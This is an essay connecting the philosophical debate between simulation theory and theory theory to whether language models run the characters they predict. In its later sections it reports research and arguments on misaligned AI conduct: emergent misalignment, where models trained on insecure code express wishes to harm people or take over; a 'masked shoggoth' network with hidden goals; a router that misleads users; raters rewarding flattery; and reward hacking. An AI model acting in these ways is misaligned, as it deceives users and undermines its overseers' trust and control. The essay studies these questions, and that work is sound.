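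No single version fit the data best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal best explains everything they have seen, and they calculated that an ideal reasoner would have made the same choice in each experiment. This is reasonable, but it gives the account a good deal of freedom to fit the data. The data are also averages across people, which can follow a rule that no individual uses.

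The last column was meant as a simple alternative, a rule that uses only the most recent move. It did nearly as well as the best version in the first experiment, because most paths pointed to one goal. It did worse when the latest moves were ambiguous and only the earlier part of the path was informative. But Baker and colleagues built this rule as a special case of the changing-goal version, so it also uses the planner's values. The comparison therefore shows that people take the whole path into account, but it doesn't test whether they consider plans at all.

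Better evidence for planning comes from rooms where the wall had a gap. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. The same path around a solid wall didn't have this effect. People were apparently considering the shortcut the alien could have taken.

The 2009 model also assumes that the agent can see everything, so the agent's beliefs always match the world. It would therefore predict that Maxi goes to the drawer, which is the mistake three-year-olds make. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to infer beliefs and desires together, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the agent has perceived. If Maxi walks to the cupboard, an observer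 using such a model would compare pairs of beliefs and desires. Wanting chocolate and thinking it is in the cupboard explains his walk much better than wanting chocolate and thinking it is in the drawer. The second pair was also unlikely beforehand, because he was out when his mother moved the chocolate.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to social goals, such as helping someone up a hill or getting in her way. These extensions make the view more realistic but the computations harder to do in one's head. Finding the best plan for an agent who is unsure about the world is in general computationally intractable, as the 2009 paper acknowledges, so people would have to approximate it.

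### The planner inside the theory

The values −3 and −5 in the corridor example came from working out what someone who wanted A should do, and then what someone who wanted B should do, not from Bayes' rule. In a corridor this takes only counting, but in a maze the observer has to find good routes to each goal from wherever the agent might be. The most exact form of theory theory therefore includes a planning calculation, which the observer has to carry out even for goals the agent never had.

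An observer could avoid the calculation by storing how often people with each goal have gone each way. Some earlier computer programs used frequencies estimated from large sets of observed actions. But a record of choices in one maze is little help in another, whereas the observer can apply a planner to any maze they can describe.

This brings theory theory closer to simulation. The observer knows that people plan efficiently, and she applies that principle by planning. Some philosophers would call this theory-driven simulation. The two sides still disagree about whether the observer uses her own planner or a separate one that belongs to her theory of other people. The 2009 results are consistent with both views.

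Baker and colleagues propose a test that might decide between simulation theory and theory theory. Researchers could measure how each observer plans her own route through a maze, then check whether working backwards from her way of planning predicts how she interprets others. Mazes where people plan badly would be the most informative. An observer whose planning habit leads her into dead ends is probably using her own planner if she reads the same habit into other people, but probably not if she expects them to take the efficient route that she misses.

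### Dividing the work

Stich and Nichols came to think that the dispute was badly framed. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, they distinguish many varieties of simulation and argue that asking which side wins is not useful. Their 2003 book *Mindreading* argues that people use theory for some tasks and simulation for others.

According to Nichols and Stich, we use simulation to predict what someone will infer from her beliefs, applying our own reasoning as in Heal's multiplication example. We also use our own planner to work out how she could reach a goal, which is the calculation that supplies the values in inverse planning. In their account, we use knowledge about minds to work out what she perceives, what she wants, and where her beliefs differ from ours. Otherwise, we assume that she shares our beliefs.

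In the chess example, you would use knowledge to judge that your opponent wants your bishop and has not noticed the rook behind it. You would then use your own planner to find the move that seems to win the bishop. Nichols and Stich decided which predictions rely on knowledge and which on simulation partly by looking at the mistakes people make. People are good at predicting one another's inferences but often bad at predicting one another's desires, which would be odd if they predicted desires with the same mechanism that produces their own.

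Josef Perner, who devised the Maxi test with Heinz Wimmer, also argued for a mixture of simulation and theory. On his view, a predictor needs some theory to know which states to recreate and what she can infer from the result about the other person. For example, she has to know that someone who was out of the room did not see what happened there. Simulation can then supply much of the detail about what the person will think, which no manageable theory could list.

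Goldman gives simulation the largest role. In 1989 he already allowed that people often predict from stored information alone, but held that they had originally got this information from simulations. In *Simulating Minds* (2006) he defends an explicit hybrid of theory and simulation. On this account, to explain what someone did, you use knowledge to choose which beliefs and desires to try, and simulation to test them. Knowledge also helps you choose the pretend inputs when you predict a decision, but your own decision mechanism takes the step from those inputs to the choice. He thinks recognising a basic emotion such as disgust in someone's face needs no theorising, because the observer undergoes something of the same emotion.

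## Two readings of machines that predict people

Goldman's observer can undergo a little of someone else's disgust because she has the same emotional machinery. A language model starts training with random weights and no such machinery, so whatever it later uses to predict a disgusted character must come from training on text.

Writers on AI disagree about what training on human text produces. Some expect a detached model that predicts people without going through anything like their deciding or feeling, inside a system that stays quite unlike a person. Others think the training produces working characters, and that someone who talks to an AI assistant is mostly dealing with one of them.

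### The actress in the bar

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, gave an early version of the detached view in his essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He starts from a strong form of simulation theory. He argues that brains are so complicated that a person who studied other minds the way we study gravity or cars would not find a good hypothesis in a lifetime. In his view, we can understand other people only because our own brains are very similar to theirs, so we can put our brains into a similar state and see what they do. He calls this empathy, and uses "sympathy" for something further, such as hurting when someone else hurts.

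Yudkowsky then denies that an AI would have to work this way. People use their own brains to model others partly because they can't rearrange them. In a dark room, you can't lend your visual cortex to hearing, whereas a computer can stop processing images and use the spare capacity for sound. An AI could also set capacity aside for modelling people. Yudkowsky imagines one that cares only about making paperclips but still needs human cooperation. It would treat people like a machine with some levers that make it pay out coins and others that make it fire a bullet.

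Yudkowsky's essay leaves open whether the AI would run a mind to predict people. He suggests that it could "create a separate mind-instance", perhaps with different algorithms to suit a target so unlike itself. If that instance went through a human's reasoning, the AI would be running the human, though not in its own mind. A few lines later, he has the AI model the other mind directly, as one more hypothesis about the world. Either method serves his purpose, which is to show that an AI could understand us without caring about us, but the two differ in whether predicting an agent means running one.

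Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied the idea to language models in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an excellent actress learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. You wouldn't expect her to become permanently drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network, he would soon learn not to make her drunk, because she might then confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Likewise, training on people's accounts of psychedelic trips wouldn't distort a network's own processing in a similar way, because the network might then expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese.

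The argument has five premises:

1. Humans can use their own brains as templates for other people's because human brains are alike.
2. A language model starts out with no such likeness to the people it has to predict.
3. Being in the target's state would make the predictions worse.
4. Reasoning well about an uncertain event usually means tracking many possibilities, and seldom resembles a detailed replay of the event.
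5. Where a predictor does use a detailed simulation, the simulation doesn't usually leak out and turn the predictor into its target.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should not expect a network to become much like a human by learning to predict humans. They do not claim that a machine could never have anything like a human mental state.

Most of this would still hold if simulation theory were wrong about people. Humans would then predict others from knowledge, and we would have even less reason to expect a machine to enter the state of the agent it predicts.

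An untrained network is not like a person, so it can't use itself as a stand-in for one, but we can't infer from this what the network will contain after training on trillions of tokens. Heal's predictor multiplies 120 by 13 to find out what someone else will answer. A network that has learned to multiply can do that too, although it couldn't when training began.

Drunkenness is also a convenient example because it impairs every kind of thinking. Most of the states a predictor has to deal with don't do that. If one part of a network took on Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the cupboard, and the rest kept track of where the chocolate really is, the network's predictions wouldn't suffer. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that the actress might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk. So the damage that drunkenness would do is a reason to expect training to keep the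 target's state contained, but a much weaker reason to expect that nothing like the state occurs.

Tracking many possibilities is also compatible with simulation. The observer in the corridor example worked out what a person with each goal would do and averaged the results, which amounts to running two short simulations. A single replay would have given her one next step and no probabilities, and I suspect few simulation theorists had that in mind.

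Whether simulated states leak into the simulator's own is an empirical question, and actors and children at play provide some evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim only with examples, and they concede that a detailed simulation is sometimes the most effective way to predict. Their premises make it unlikely that a whole network turns into the people it predicts, but some part of it might still run them.

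Yudkowsky and Soares go further when they imagine a company training a network only on kind things people have written. Its kindness "wouldn't be real", they write, any more than an actress's lines are. The five premises give this claim little support because they concern a predictor that must keep many different people distinct. A network that only has to predict kind speakers never has to tell Alice from a drunk Carol. Yudkowsky and Soares leave their opponents to show that an actress trained to play a single character would come to resemble that character.

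### Characters made by prediction

A text predictor often does better if it infers who is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Each article has one author, who belongs to one of three equally common types. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them without author labels.

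A short calculation shows why the author matters. Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and the first five statements in an article all come from set A. A B-type author can't have written them. An A-type author always draws from set A and an O-type author does so half the time, so five statements in a row from set A are 2⁵ = 32 times as likely from an A-type. Therefore, the probability that the author is an A-type is 32/33, or about 0.97. The probability that the next statement also comes from set A is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 0.985.

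A network that ignored the author would put this probability at 0.5, since half the statements in the encyclopedia come from each set. If the next statement does come from set A, the penalty for predicting the set is about 0.015 for the network that infers the author and 0.69 for the one that doesn't. Training therefore favours inferring the author, even though that isn't an explicit objective.

Andreas's network learned to distinguish the types of author. From its internal state at the fifth token of an article, a simple formula could identify the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. But the network as a whole has no beliefs of its own about the world of the encyclopedia. Without a fixed starting state, it wrote articles that fit an A-type author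 31% of the time, a B-type 33% of the time, and only an O-type the remaining 36%. Andreas says that the network is clearly not an agent, but that the right internal state will make it act like one of the authors.

Andreas claims that real language models, when predicting text, sometimes form a partial and approximate representation of what the author, or someone in the text, believes, wants and intends. He also claims that this representation affects what they generate, as a person's beliefs and intentions affect what she writes. In one of his examples, GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, continued a story about Pat, who sees a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball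 to land first, and added that this was incorrect. GPT-3 had distinguished Pat's belief from the facts, as a child must do with Maxi's belief.

GPT-3 also produced a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, even though their mother had always made it for them. No author with coherent beliefs would write that, so the model can't have been modeling such an author very closely.

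A language model also picks up its speaker as it writes, unlike a person, who has beliefs before she starts. Andreas imagines a model that has produced the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to draw the word "sentient". It then has to write as someone who believes in sentient rutabagas would, though no such person was in the text before that word.

All this is good evidence that predictors represent authors, but it does little to show that they run them. The encyclopedia's authors never decide anything, so a predictor could get the same results from a stored label for the type of author and a table of frequencies. Andreas uses the term "agent simulation", but he compares the beliefs and goals involved to those in a robot's planning and mapping software.

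The pseudonymous writer janus emphasized the difference between the network and its characters more strongly in the September 2022 essay "Simulators". As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Janus Simulators*, people who worried about AI in the 2010s had argued over several imagined designs, such as an oracle that answers questions, and janus thought that models like GPT were none of them. On janus's view, the network is more like a law of physics, and the characters in its text are like things that move according to it. The goals belong to the characters, as with the swindler in the crime novel. The network will produce both a villain's plan and the mistake that gets him caught, just as physics applies equally to a burglar and the policeman chasing him.

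I find the comparison between a network and a law of physics more helpful for thinking about goals than for deciding whether the network runs the character it predicts. A law of physics takes the world from one state to another through every state in between, whereas a network can predict what a character will do without working through the character's reasoning.

### The persona selection model

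In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extended these ideas to AI assistants. In their account, a network learns to simulate many personas, both real and fictional, during the main phase of training. Later training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. On this view, a user who talks to Claude is dealing with something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

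Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author. In one story that a Claude model continued, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing he wants it himself. Whoever continues the story has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. It makes sense to discuss David's ambition without attributing any to the network, and Marks and colleagues think the same is true of the Assistant's preferences.

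The account also predicts that training a network on an answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would have given it. Researchers found that models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The account's explanation is that someone who slips security holes into another person's program is probably malicious in other ways too. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become malicious, because an obliging person might write it on request. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in the school play.

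The explanation is less convincing because it came after the finding. It could also have explained the models merely becoming careless, since careless programmers write a lot of insecure code. The effect of changing the prompt is better evidence, because the code stays essentially the same and the main change is in what it implies about the person who wrote it. But even this shows only that the network generalises as if it had a character in mind. Whether it works through anything like the character's reasoning depends on what happens inside it, which researchers have begun to examine directly.

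Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour can be explained by the Assistant, the character the network plays, and describe two extreme views. On the "masked shoggoth" view, the network is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. It could drop the part or distort it, as an actor playing Hamlet could make the character call for higher pay for actors. On the "operating system" view, the network is a simulation engine with no goals of its own, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. Later training may add something simple to the engine, such as a filter for sexual content, but any goals belong to the characters.

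Some positions fall between these two readings. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know the answer and nobody asks Alice, so neither character lies, but the user is still misled. Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that chooses between characters a router. A router could be very simple and still push the system's behaviour in a direction that none of its characters intends.

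### Drunkenness, arithmetic and niceness

Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) sets the two readings against each other in a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir, who argues much as Yudkowsky does, and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir repeats that predicting a conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia asks why the same reasoning doesn't also show that a network can predict the answers to modular arithmetic problems without doing the arithmetic.

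Modular arithmetic is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers have looked inside small networks trained on such sums. One kind of network places the numbers around a circle and adds them using trigonometry, much as you would count forward on a clock. Another kind averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 4 and 10 + 8 both equal 6, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line between 3 and 9. The network can therefore use the line containing the midpoint to find the sum. Both kinds of network calculate the answer, and can do so for sums that weren't in their training data.

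This example refutes the general principle that predicting a process never involves carrying it out, but it doesn't show that a predictor carries it out the way its target does. In a later dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia claims that the main phase of training solves problems by "copying the cognitive steps that humans would use". Her own example fits that claim poorly, since hardly anyone adds hours by averaging points on a circle. Those networks learned from sums with no working shown, and a network trained on people's written working might follow their steps more closely. Still, a predictor can evidently reach its target's answers by a method the target never uses.

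Doomimir replies that arithmetic is a special case. To predict drunks, you have to know what they know as well as what you know, and being drunk would get in the way. With arithmetic, there is nothing to implement besides the knowledge. He thinks niceness is like drunkenness in this respect, so a system can predict what nice people do without being nice.

Simplicia asks how being nice would get in the way. Niceness doesn't make thinking sloppy, but it could handicap a network that also has to predict cruel people, if it led the network to predict gentler behavior than theirs. This applies mainly to the first phase of training, when the network has to predict everybody. A developer who later trains it to play one kind character removes most of the reason for the network not to be kind itself.

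She also argues that we need an AI to compute nice behaviour, whether or not it has the feeling that goes with niceness. Similarly, it doesn't matter whether the actress playing a drunk is really drunk, as long as she stays in character.

Doomimir answers that different goals can produce the same outward behaviour. A con man who borrows five dollars may pay you back only so that you will lend him more next time. Training rewards a network for predicting text and for getting human raters to press a thumbs-up button. A model of a nice person helps with both, but it needn't end up controlling the system, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't control your brain.

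The same behaviour can come from different goals, but Simplicia points out that the difference must show up in behaviour under some conditions. She also points out that Doomimir's picture assumes an agent that existed before the training and uses the model of a nice person for its own ends. An employee has her own wants, so her beliefs about her boss remain only beliefs. But a language model, Simplicia says, isn't "an agent that has a model. The model is the model." If nothing else in the system has wants, a model of a nice person may be all that steers it.

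Doomimir replies, "For now." He expects any system that does powerful cognitive work to search for ways of reaching goals, and to have something like a slot for a goal. He also expects raters to make mistakes, which would reward a system for pleasing them rather than for being good. Simplicia cites an experiment in which networks learned to read handwritten digits even though only about one in twenty training labels was correct. This reassures me less than it does her, because by her own account such training works only if the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one, and if raters mostly prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth, flattery is the most common label.

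The dialogue doesn't resolve the disagreement, and neither have later events. About a year and a half later, a reviewer noted that the actress still doesn't have to be drunk to play a drunk, but that this doesn't establish whether Claude Opus 4.5 was being nice or acting nice.

### What the actor argument proves

Both sides can accept a modest version of the actor argument. A performer who can play many characters must have abilities that no single character has. She must be able to tell from a few lines which character is speaking, keep the characters apart, and supply what each of them knows. Drunk Carol can't predict Alice, and Bob can't answer Alice's questions about 2024, but a network that plays them all has to do both. Comparing a network to an author implies the same, since an author knows things her characters don't.

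This conclusion is about the performer's abilities, not her goals. A real actress has goals, but she got them from being a person, before she learned any part. A table of chess openings can contain the favourites of any number of players without having goals of its own.

To conclude that a language model has goals of its own, which might conflict with the Assistant's, you also have to assume that something in training gives the network goals that don't belong to any of the characters. In Davis's first dialogue, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Doomimir takes such goals for granted when he says that an obliging conversation generated by GPT-4 "has no bearing on the AI's actual motivations".

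One commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* objected to comparing GPT-4 to an alien actress, because the comparison implies that there is a little agent inside the model with its own goals. The commenter argued that the models became far more capable from GPT-2 to GPT-4 without becoming any more like such an agent, and that their training didn't require them to become one.

Another commenter thought that good prediction might require goals. Suppose a text gives a password in scrambled form and then asks what the password was. The scrambling is easy to do but practically impossible to undo, so the best way to predict the next words is to get the password by trying huge numbers of possibilities or paying the writer five dollars to reveal it. The first commenter replied that a network in training can only produce its prediction immediately. Steering a text to make later words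 easier to predict also wouldn't reduce the network's penalty.

This seems right about the first phase of training, but it is less reassuring about assistants that use software tools and learn from whether they complete a task. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Those networks had no human characters to reuse, so goal-directed behaviour can evidently arise without them. Marks and colleagues still expect a language model to reuse the characters it already has, because that is simpler than developing a new kind of agency. They think this could change as developers do more training based on task completion, although they had not found the Assistant character to be a worse guide to behaviour after a large increase in such training in 2025.

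A network usually shows no signs of having its own goals when it isn't playing the Assistant, and we would expect to see some if it had them. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without conversation formatting, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued the file.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask a harmless question about dice if it lands heads or request help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the task Claude prefers, while the same network before its later training usually gave each outcome a probability of about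 one half.

The model was writing the user's words here, so this wasn't simply the Assistant stating a preference. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that happen to match the Assistant's. Or, as the operating system view would have it, the Assistant's traits may have carried over into everything the network writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the network is no longer a pure predictor, because a pure predictor's odds for a fair coin wouldn't depend on what Claude prefers.

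The AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in current models works through personas, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview with him. He makes a possible exception for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its developers score a task instead of doing what they intended. Such a model may have picked up a drive towards high scores that isn't fully part of any persona.

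## What counts as running an agent

Whether a network runs the characters it predicts depends partly on what "running" means. Philosophers had the same difficulty with people predicting other people, and some concluded that there was therefore no disagreement between simulation theory and theory theory.

In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that simulation is a form of theorising. Suppose you imagine being a suspension bridge and ask what you will do when the wind blows. According to the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory*, Dennett's point was that what comes to mind depends on how much you know about the physics of such bridges. An engineer might imagine the deck starting to twist, while someone who knows no physics could imagine almost anything. Dennett saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. If he is right, a chess player who puts herself in her opponent's place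 is only using what she already knows about how players think.

Goldman replied in 1989 that there are two kinds of simulation. In a theory-driven simulation, the predictor works out each step from knowledge of the target, as when you imagine the bridge. In a process-driven simulation, the steps come from a process of the same kind as the target's, as with the two pocket calculators. On Goldman's view, Dennett's example tells us little about how people predict each other, because a person has a decision mechanism like other people's but no mechanism that works like a bridge.

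A process-driven simulation still needs a little theory. The predictor has to assume that other people would probably think as she would in the same situation. Many simulation theorists accept this, because the assumption only gives her a reason to simulate, and she can't predict from it alone what the other person will decide.

Goldman's reply answers the bridge example well. But theory theorists think our knowledge of minds is tacit, so a process that the predictor uses without being able to describe it might itself be a tacit theory.

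### Could the process be a theory?

Making correct predictions isn't enough to count as having a tacit theory. Robins points out in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge* that someone could behave as if she had the theory without having it, or could use a different theory that gives the same answers.

Davies developed a stricter criterion from a suggestion by the philosopher Gareth Evans. A person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its principles, she has a separate inner element that helps cause the judgments the principle is used to derive. Evidence for this comes from which of her judgments change together. If a single loss disrupts every judgment that depends on one principle and leaves her other judgments intact, she probably had an element for that principle.

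A process-driven simulation could meet this criterion. Davies notes that where two proofs in a psychological theory use the same axiom, two simulations might use the same piece of machinery. This is why Heal thinks that consulting a disconnected mind, or a spare one kept for predicting other people, would amount to having a tacit theory. Robins argues that every version of simulation theory collapses into theory theory in this way.

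Davies tries to prevent the collapse by distinguishing two things a predictor might imagine. Your chess opponent might imagine "I believe that the bishop is undefended", which is a thought about a mind, and the machinery that leads her from one such thought to another could embody a theory of minds. Or she might simply imagine that the bishop is undefended. This is a thought about chess, so the machinery that leads her from it to further thoughts would embody at most a theory of chess.

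Heal replies that the predictor still starts with a thought about what someone believes and ends with a thought about what that person will do. Whatever the predictor imagines in between, the whole process connects thoughts about minds, so it can still meet the criterion.

The danger of collapse may depend on the kind of reasoning being simulated. According to Ravenscroft, in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, the risk is small for theoretical reasoning, which is reasoning about what is the case. It is very great for practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, if that reasoning is "Humean", meaning roughly that it takes a desire as well as a belief to move anyone to act. The two might differ because the theory theorist's main principle describes how wanting and believing are connected to acting. Someone who goes to the shop because she wants a banana is following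 that connection, while someone who infers that the shop has fruit because it has bananas is following a connection between bananas and fruit.

Another way to preserve the dispute is to narrow the meaning of "theory". Goldman suggested in 1992 that a theory has to contain information about causal generalisations. Stich and Nichols proposed that simulation theory is right if people predict others from the same store of information that guides their own decisions, and theory theory is right if they use a separate store. Davies points out that theory theorists might then have to defend the claim that people have two copies of the same theory. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on whether people consult their own mind or a duplicate of it.

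Goldman later answered, in 2006, that a process can be a simulation at one level and use a theory at a lower one. Suppose your brain makes decisions by following stored rules. If you ran that process on someone else's beliefs and desires, you would still be simulating that person.

This answer seems right, and it shows how little the collapse argument proves. A working copy of a mechanism also stores information about it, so anyone who can consult the copy has a theory in a broad sense. But many theories are not working copies. An aerodynamics textbook, for example, describes airflow without reproducing it as a wind tunnel does. Even if we call both the textbook and the wind tunnel theories, we can still ask whether a predictor goes through something like the target's own process.

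### Resemblance and reuse

"Something like" has proved difficult to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through several definitions, using an example in which Lisa looks at a yellow banana while you picture one. Simulation theorists want to say that your mental image simulates her visual experience.

The simplest definition is that one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in significant respects, which might include what the states are about, what they lead to, how they feel, or what happens in the brain. Suppose you imagine a banana while Lisa looks at one. Your image resembles her experience, but resemblance is symmetric, so her experience also resembles your image. By this definition, she would be simulating you just by looking at a banana.

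Goldman therefore added that the state must fulfill one of its functions by resembling the other state, which rules out Lisa. One function of a mental image is plausibly to resemble seeing, but seeing does not have the function of resembling mental images.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a state could fit Goldman's definition even if it was produced by applying a theory. The encyclopedia article illustrates her objection with Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner, who knows so much about vision that she can produce an image of a banana by reasoning alone. Her image is meant to resemble Lisa's experience and does, so it fits the definition. But Rosanna produced it by applying a body of knowledge, which is what theory theorists say people do. A definition of simulation that includes her can't distinguish simulation theory from theory theory.

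Hurley defined simulation by reuse instead. You use your visual mechanism to see, which is its primary job, and reuse it to do something else, such as produce a mental image. One state simulates another if the same type of mechanism produces both, through reuse for the first and ordinary use for the second. Rosanna's image came from her reasoning mechanism, so it doesn't count as a simulation.

In this definition, a mechanism is a type of physical structure, such as a part of the brain. A process is what such a structure computes, regardless of what the structure is made of. A brain and a computer can both work out the grammar of a sentence, so they can share a process without sharing a mechanism.

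Goldman answered with another example. While Lisa looks at her banana, you use your visual mechanism to picture the Golden Gate Bridge. You are reusing the right mechanism, but it would be bizarre to say that you are simulating what Lisa sees.

The encyclopedia article therefore combines the two ideas, so that one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other and comes from reusing the same type of mechanism. This rules out Lisa, who isn't reusing anything, as well as Rosanna and the Golden Gate Bridge.

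The combined definition still has an odd consequence. If Napoleon pictured a red apple one night in 1815, he was simulating what a woman called Angelina saw when she looked at a red apple yesterday. The encyclopedia article replies that "simulation" is a technical term and doesn't have to match ordinary usage. The example also shows that simulating someone isn't enough to predict her. Napoleon would also have had to take his image as showing what Angelina would see, and he had never heard of her.

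### Two mechanisms that follow the same principles

The encyclopedia article credits Heal with a harder case, in which people have two decision mechanisms that follow exactly the same logical principles. One takes real beliefs and desires and produces real decisions, while the other takes imagined beliefs and desires and produces imagined decisions. If you use the second mechanism to work out what someone will do, you aren't simulating her by the combined definition, because her decision came from the first. Heal concludes that a definition of simulation shouldn't mention mechanisms at all.

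Currie and Ravenscroft prefer the hypothesis that people have only one mechanism, because it is simpler and because imagined beliefs mix with real ones. These are reasons to think that people are not built as Heal imagined, but they don't settle whether a predictor built that way would be simulating. That question may not matter much for human beings, but it does for machines. If simulation requires the same type of physical structure, a computer could follow every step of someone's deliberation and still not be simulating her, because it isn't made of neurons. It is hard to see what we would learn from a definition that rules machines out in advance.

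It is also difficult to say when two structures are of the same type. Heal remarks that brain researchers might find that different areas are active when people reason about what is the case than when they reason about what might be. She thinks it would be very unclear whether this finding refuted the idea that people run their reasoning off-line.

### What the simulation is a simulation of

Goldman also separates two meanings of "simulation". A computer model of the weather generates descriptions of rain and wind without producing either. A moving scale model of the solar system has parts that actually go round one another. According to Goldman, simulation theorists mean the kind that replicates its target, while theory theorists think mindreading is more like the weather model.

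Some systems do both. *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control* (Herschbach, 2008) examines a computational model of how the brain guides a reaching hand. In this model, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy to a forward model, which predicts the visual signal that the movement will produce. The brain can then correct a bad movement without waiting for the actual signal.

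Researchers often say that a forward model simulates the body. Herschbach argues that it only represents the body, since no part of it replicates an arm. But its output resembles the visual signal the brain is about to receive, so it can count as replicating another state of the same brain.

An observer can also use the same system to work out what someone else is reaching for. The observer takes on a goal the other person might have, and the observer's movement planner produces commands that never reach the muscles. Herschbach concludes that this use does involve replication, because the observer's goal and planning resemble those of the person being watched. So we have to ask both whether a predictor is running a simulation and which part of the target the simulation replicates.

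### Four ways to predict Frank

To compare the options, suppose Frank is deciding how many beers to order. The first is worth €9 to him, and each further one is worth €2 less than the one before. He considers the beers in turn and orders each one that is worth at least its price. At €4 a beer, he orders the first three, which are worth €9, €7 and €5, and stops at the fourth, which is worth only €3.

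Someone who wants to predict how many he will order could do it in four ways:

- **Reuse.** Anna imagines being in the café with Frank's tastes and lets her own decision mechanism deal with each beer in turn. She finds that she would buy a third at €4 but not a fourth.
- **A separate process.** A computer program starts with the number 9 and compares it with the price. If the number is at least as high, the program counts one beer, subtracts 2 and compares again. It stops after counting three.
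- **Another method.** A formula subtracts the price from 11, halves the result and rounds down. At €4 this gives 3.5, which rounds down to 3. The formula is correct for every whole-euro price from €1 to €10, but it never considers a particular beer.
- **Looking it up.** A waiter has a card that lists those ten prices with a number next to each. The number next to €4 is 3.

The table shows which of these count as simulating Frank's decision under each definition. Here, giving the same answer is enough for resemblance, and a program's states can stand in for mental states. The original definitions apply only to mental states, so taken literally they might exclude everything except Anna.

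| Definition | Anna | Program | Formula | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resemblance with a function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reuse of the same type of mechanism | Yes | No | No | No |
| Resemblance and reuse | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same steps, whatever the mechanism | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The two resemblance definitions include all four methods because each method gives the right number and is meant to. We could make the definitions stricter by requiring a method's steps, as well as its answer, to resemble Frank's. They would then include Anna and the program and exclude the formula and the card, as the last row does. That row follows Heal's advice to leave mechanisms out of the definition.

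The last row gives the most useful meaning of "running an agent" because it concerns how the predictor reaches a prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. It includes an observer who does inverse planning, whether she uses her own planner, as Anna does, or a separate one. It would also include the separate mind-instance that Yudkowsky imagined an AI creating, if that instance went through a person's reasoning.

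You can test whether a method follows Frank's steps by changing something partway through. Suppose the café raises the price from €4 to €8 after his second beer. The third is worth €5 to him, so he stops at two. The program also stops at two if you change the price after its second count, because its state then corresponds to Frank having ordered two beers. Neither the formula nor the card has such a state. The formula gives three if you enter €4 and one if you enter €8, and both are wrong.

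You can also change Frank's preferences. If he tires of beer faster, so that each one is worth €3 less than the one before, you change only one number in the program. In the formula you have to replace both the 11 and the 2, and on the card you have to correct six of the ten entries. This test is much like Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge, since it depends on which answers change together. By that criterion, the program may well have a tacit theory of Frank, which is compatible with its also running his decision.

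Whether a method counts as running Frank also depends on how Frank decides. If he worked out the right number for each price years ago and now reads it off a card in his wallet, the waiter with his own card would follow the same steps as Frank, and the program would do something Frank no longer does.

The program runs one of Frank's decisions, which is a very small part of Frank. Choosing how many beers to buy is partly a calculation, and the program does that part when it compares a value with a price. Carrying out the steps of a calculation is calculating, even if the purpose is to predict someone else's answer. This makes the program different from the weather model, which only describes the weather. The program lacks everything else that goes with Frank's wanting a beer, such as his thirst and the way the smell from the café attracts him.

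### Predictors with no mind of their own

Anna could reuse her decision mechanism because she already had one for making her own choices. An untrained language model has no such mechanism, so it can't do the same.

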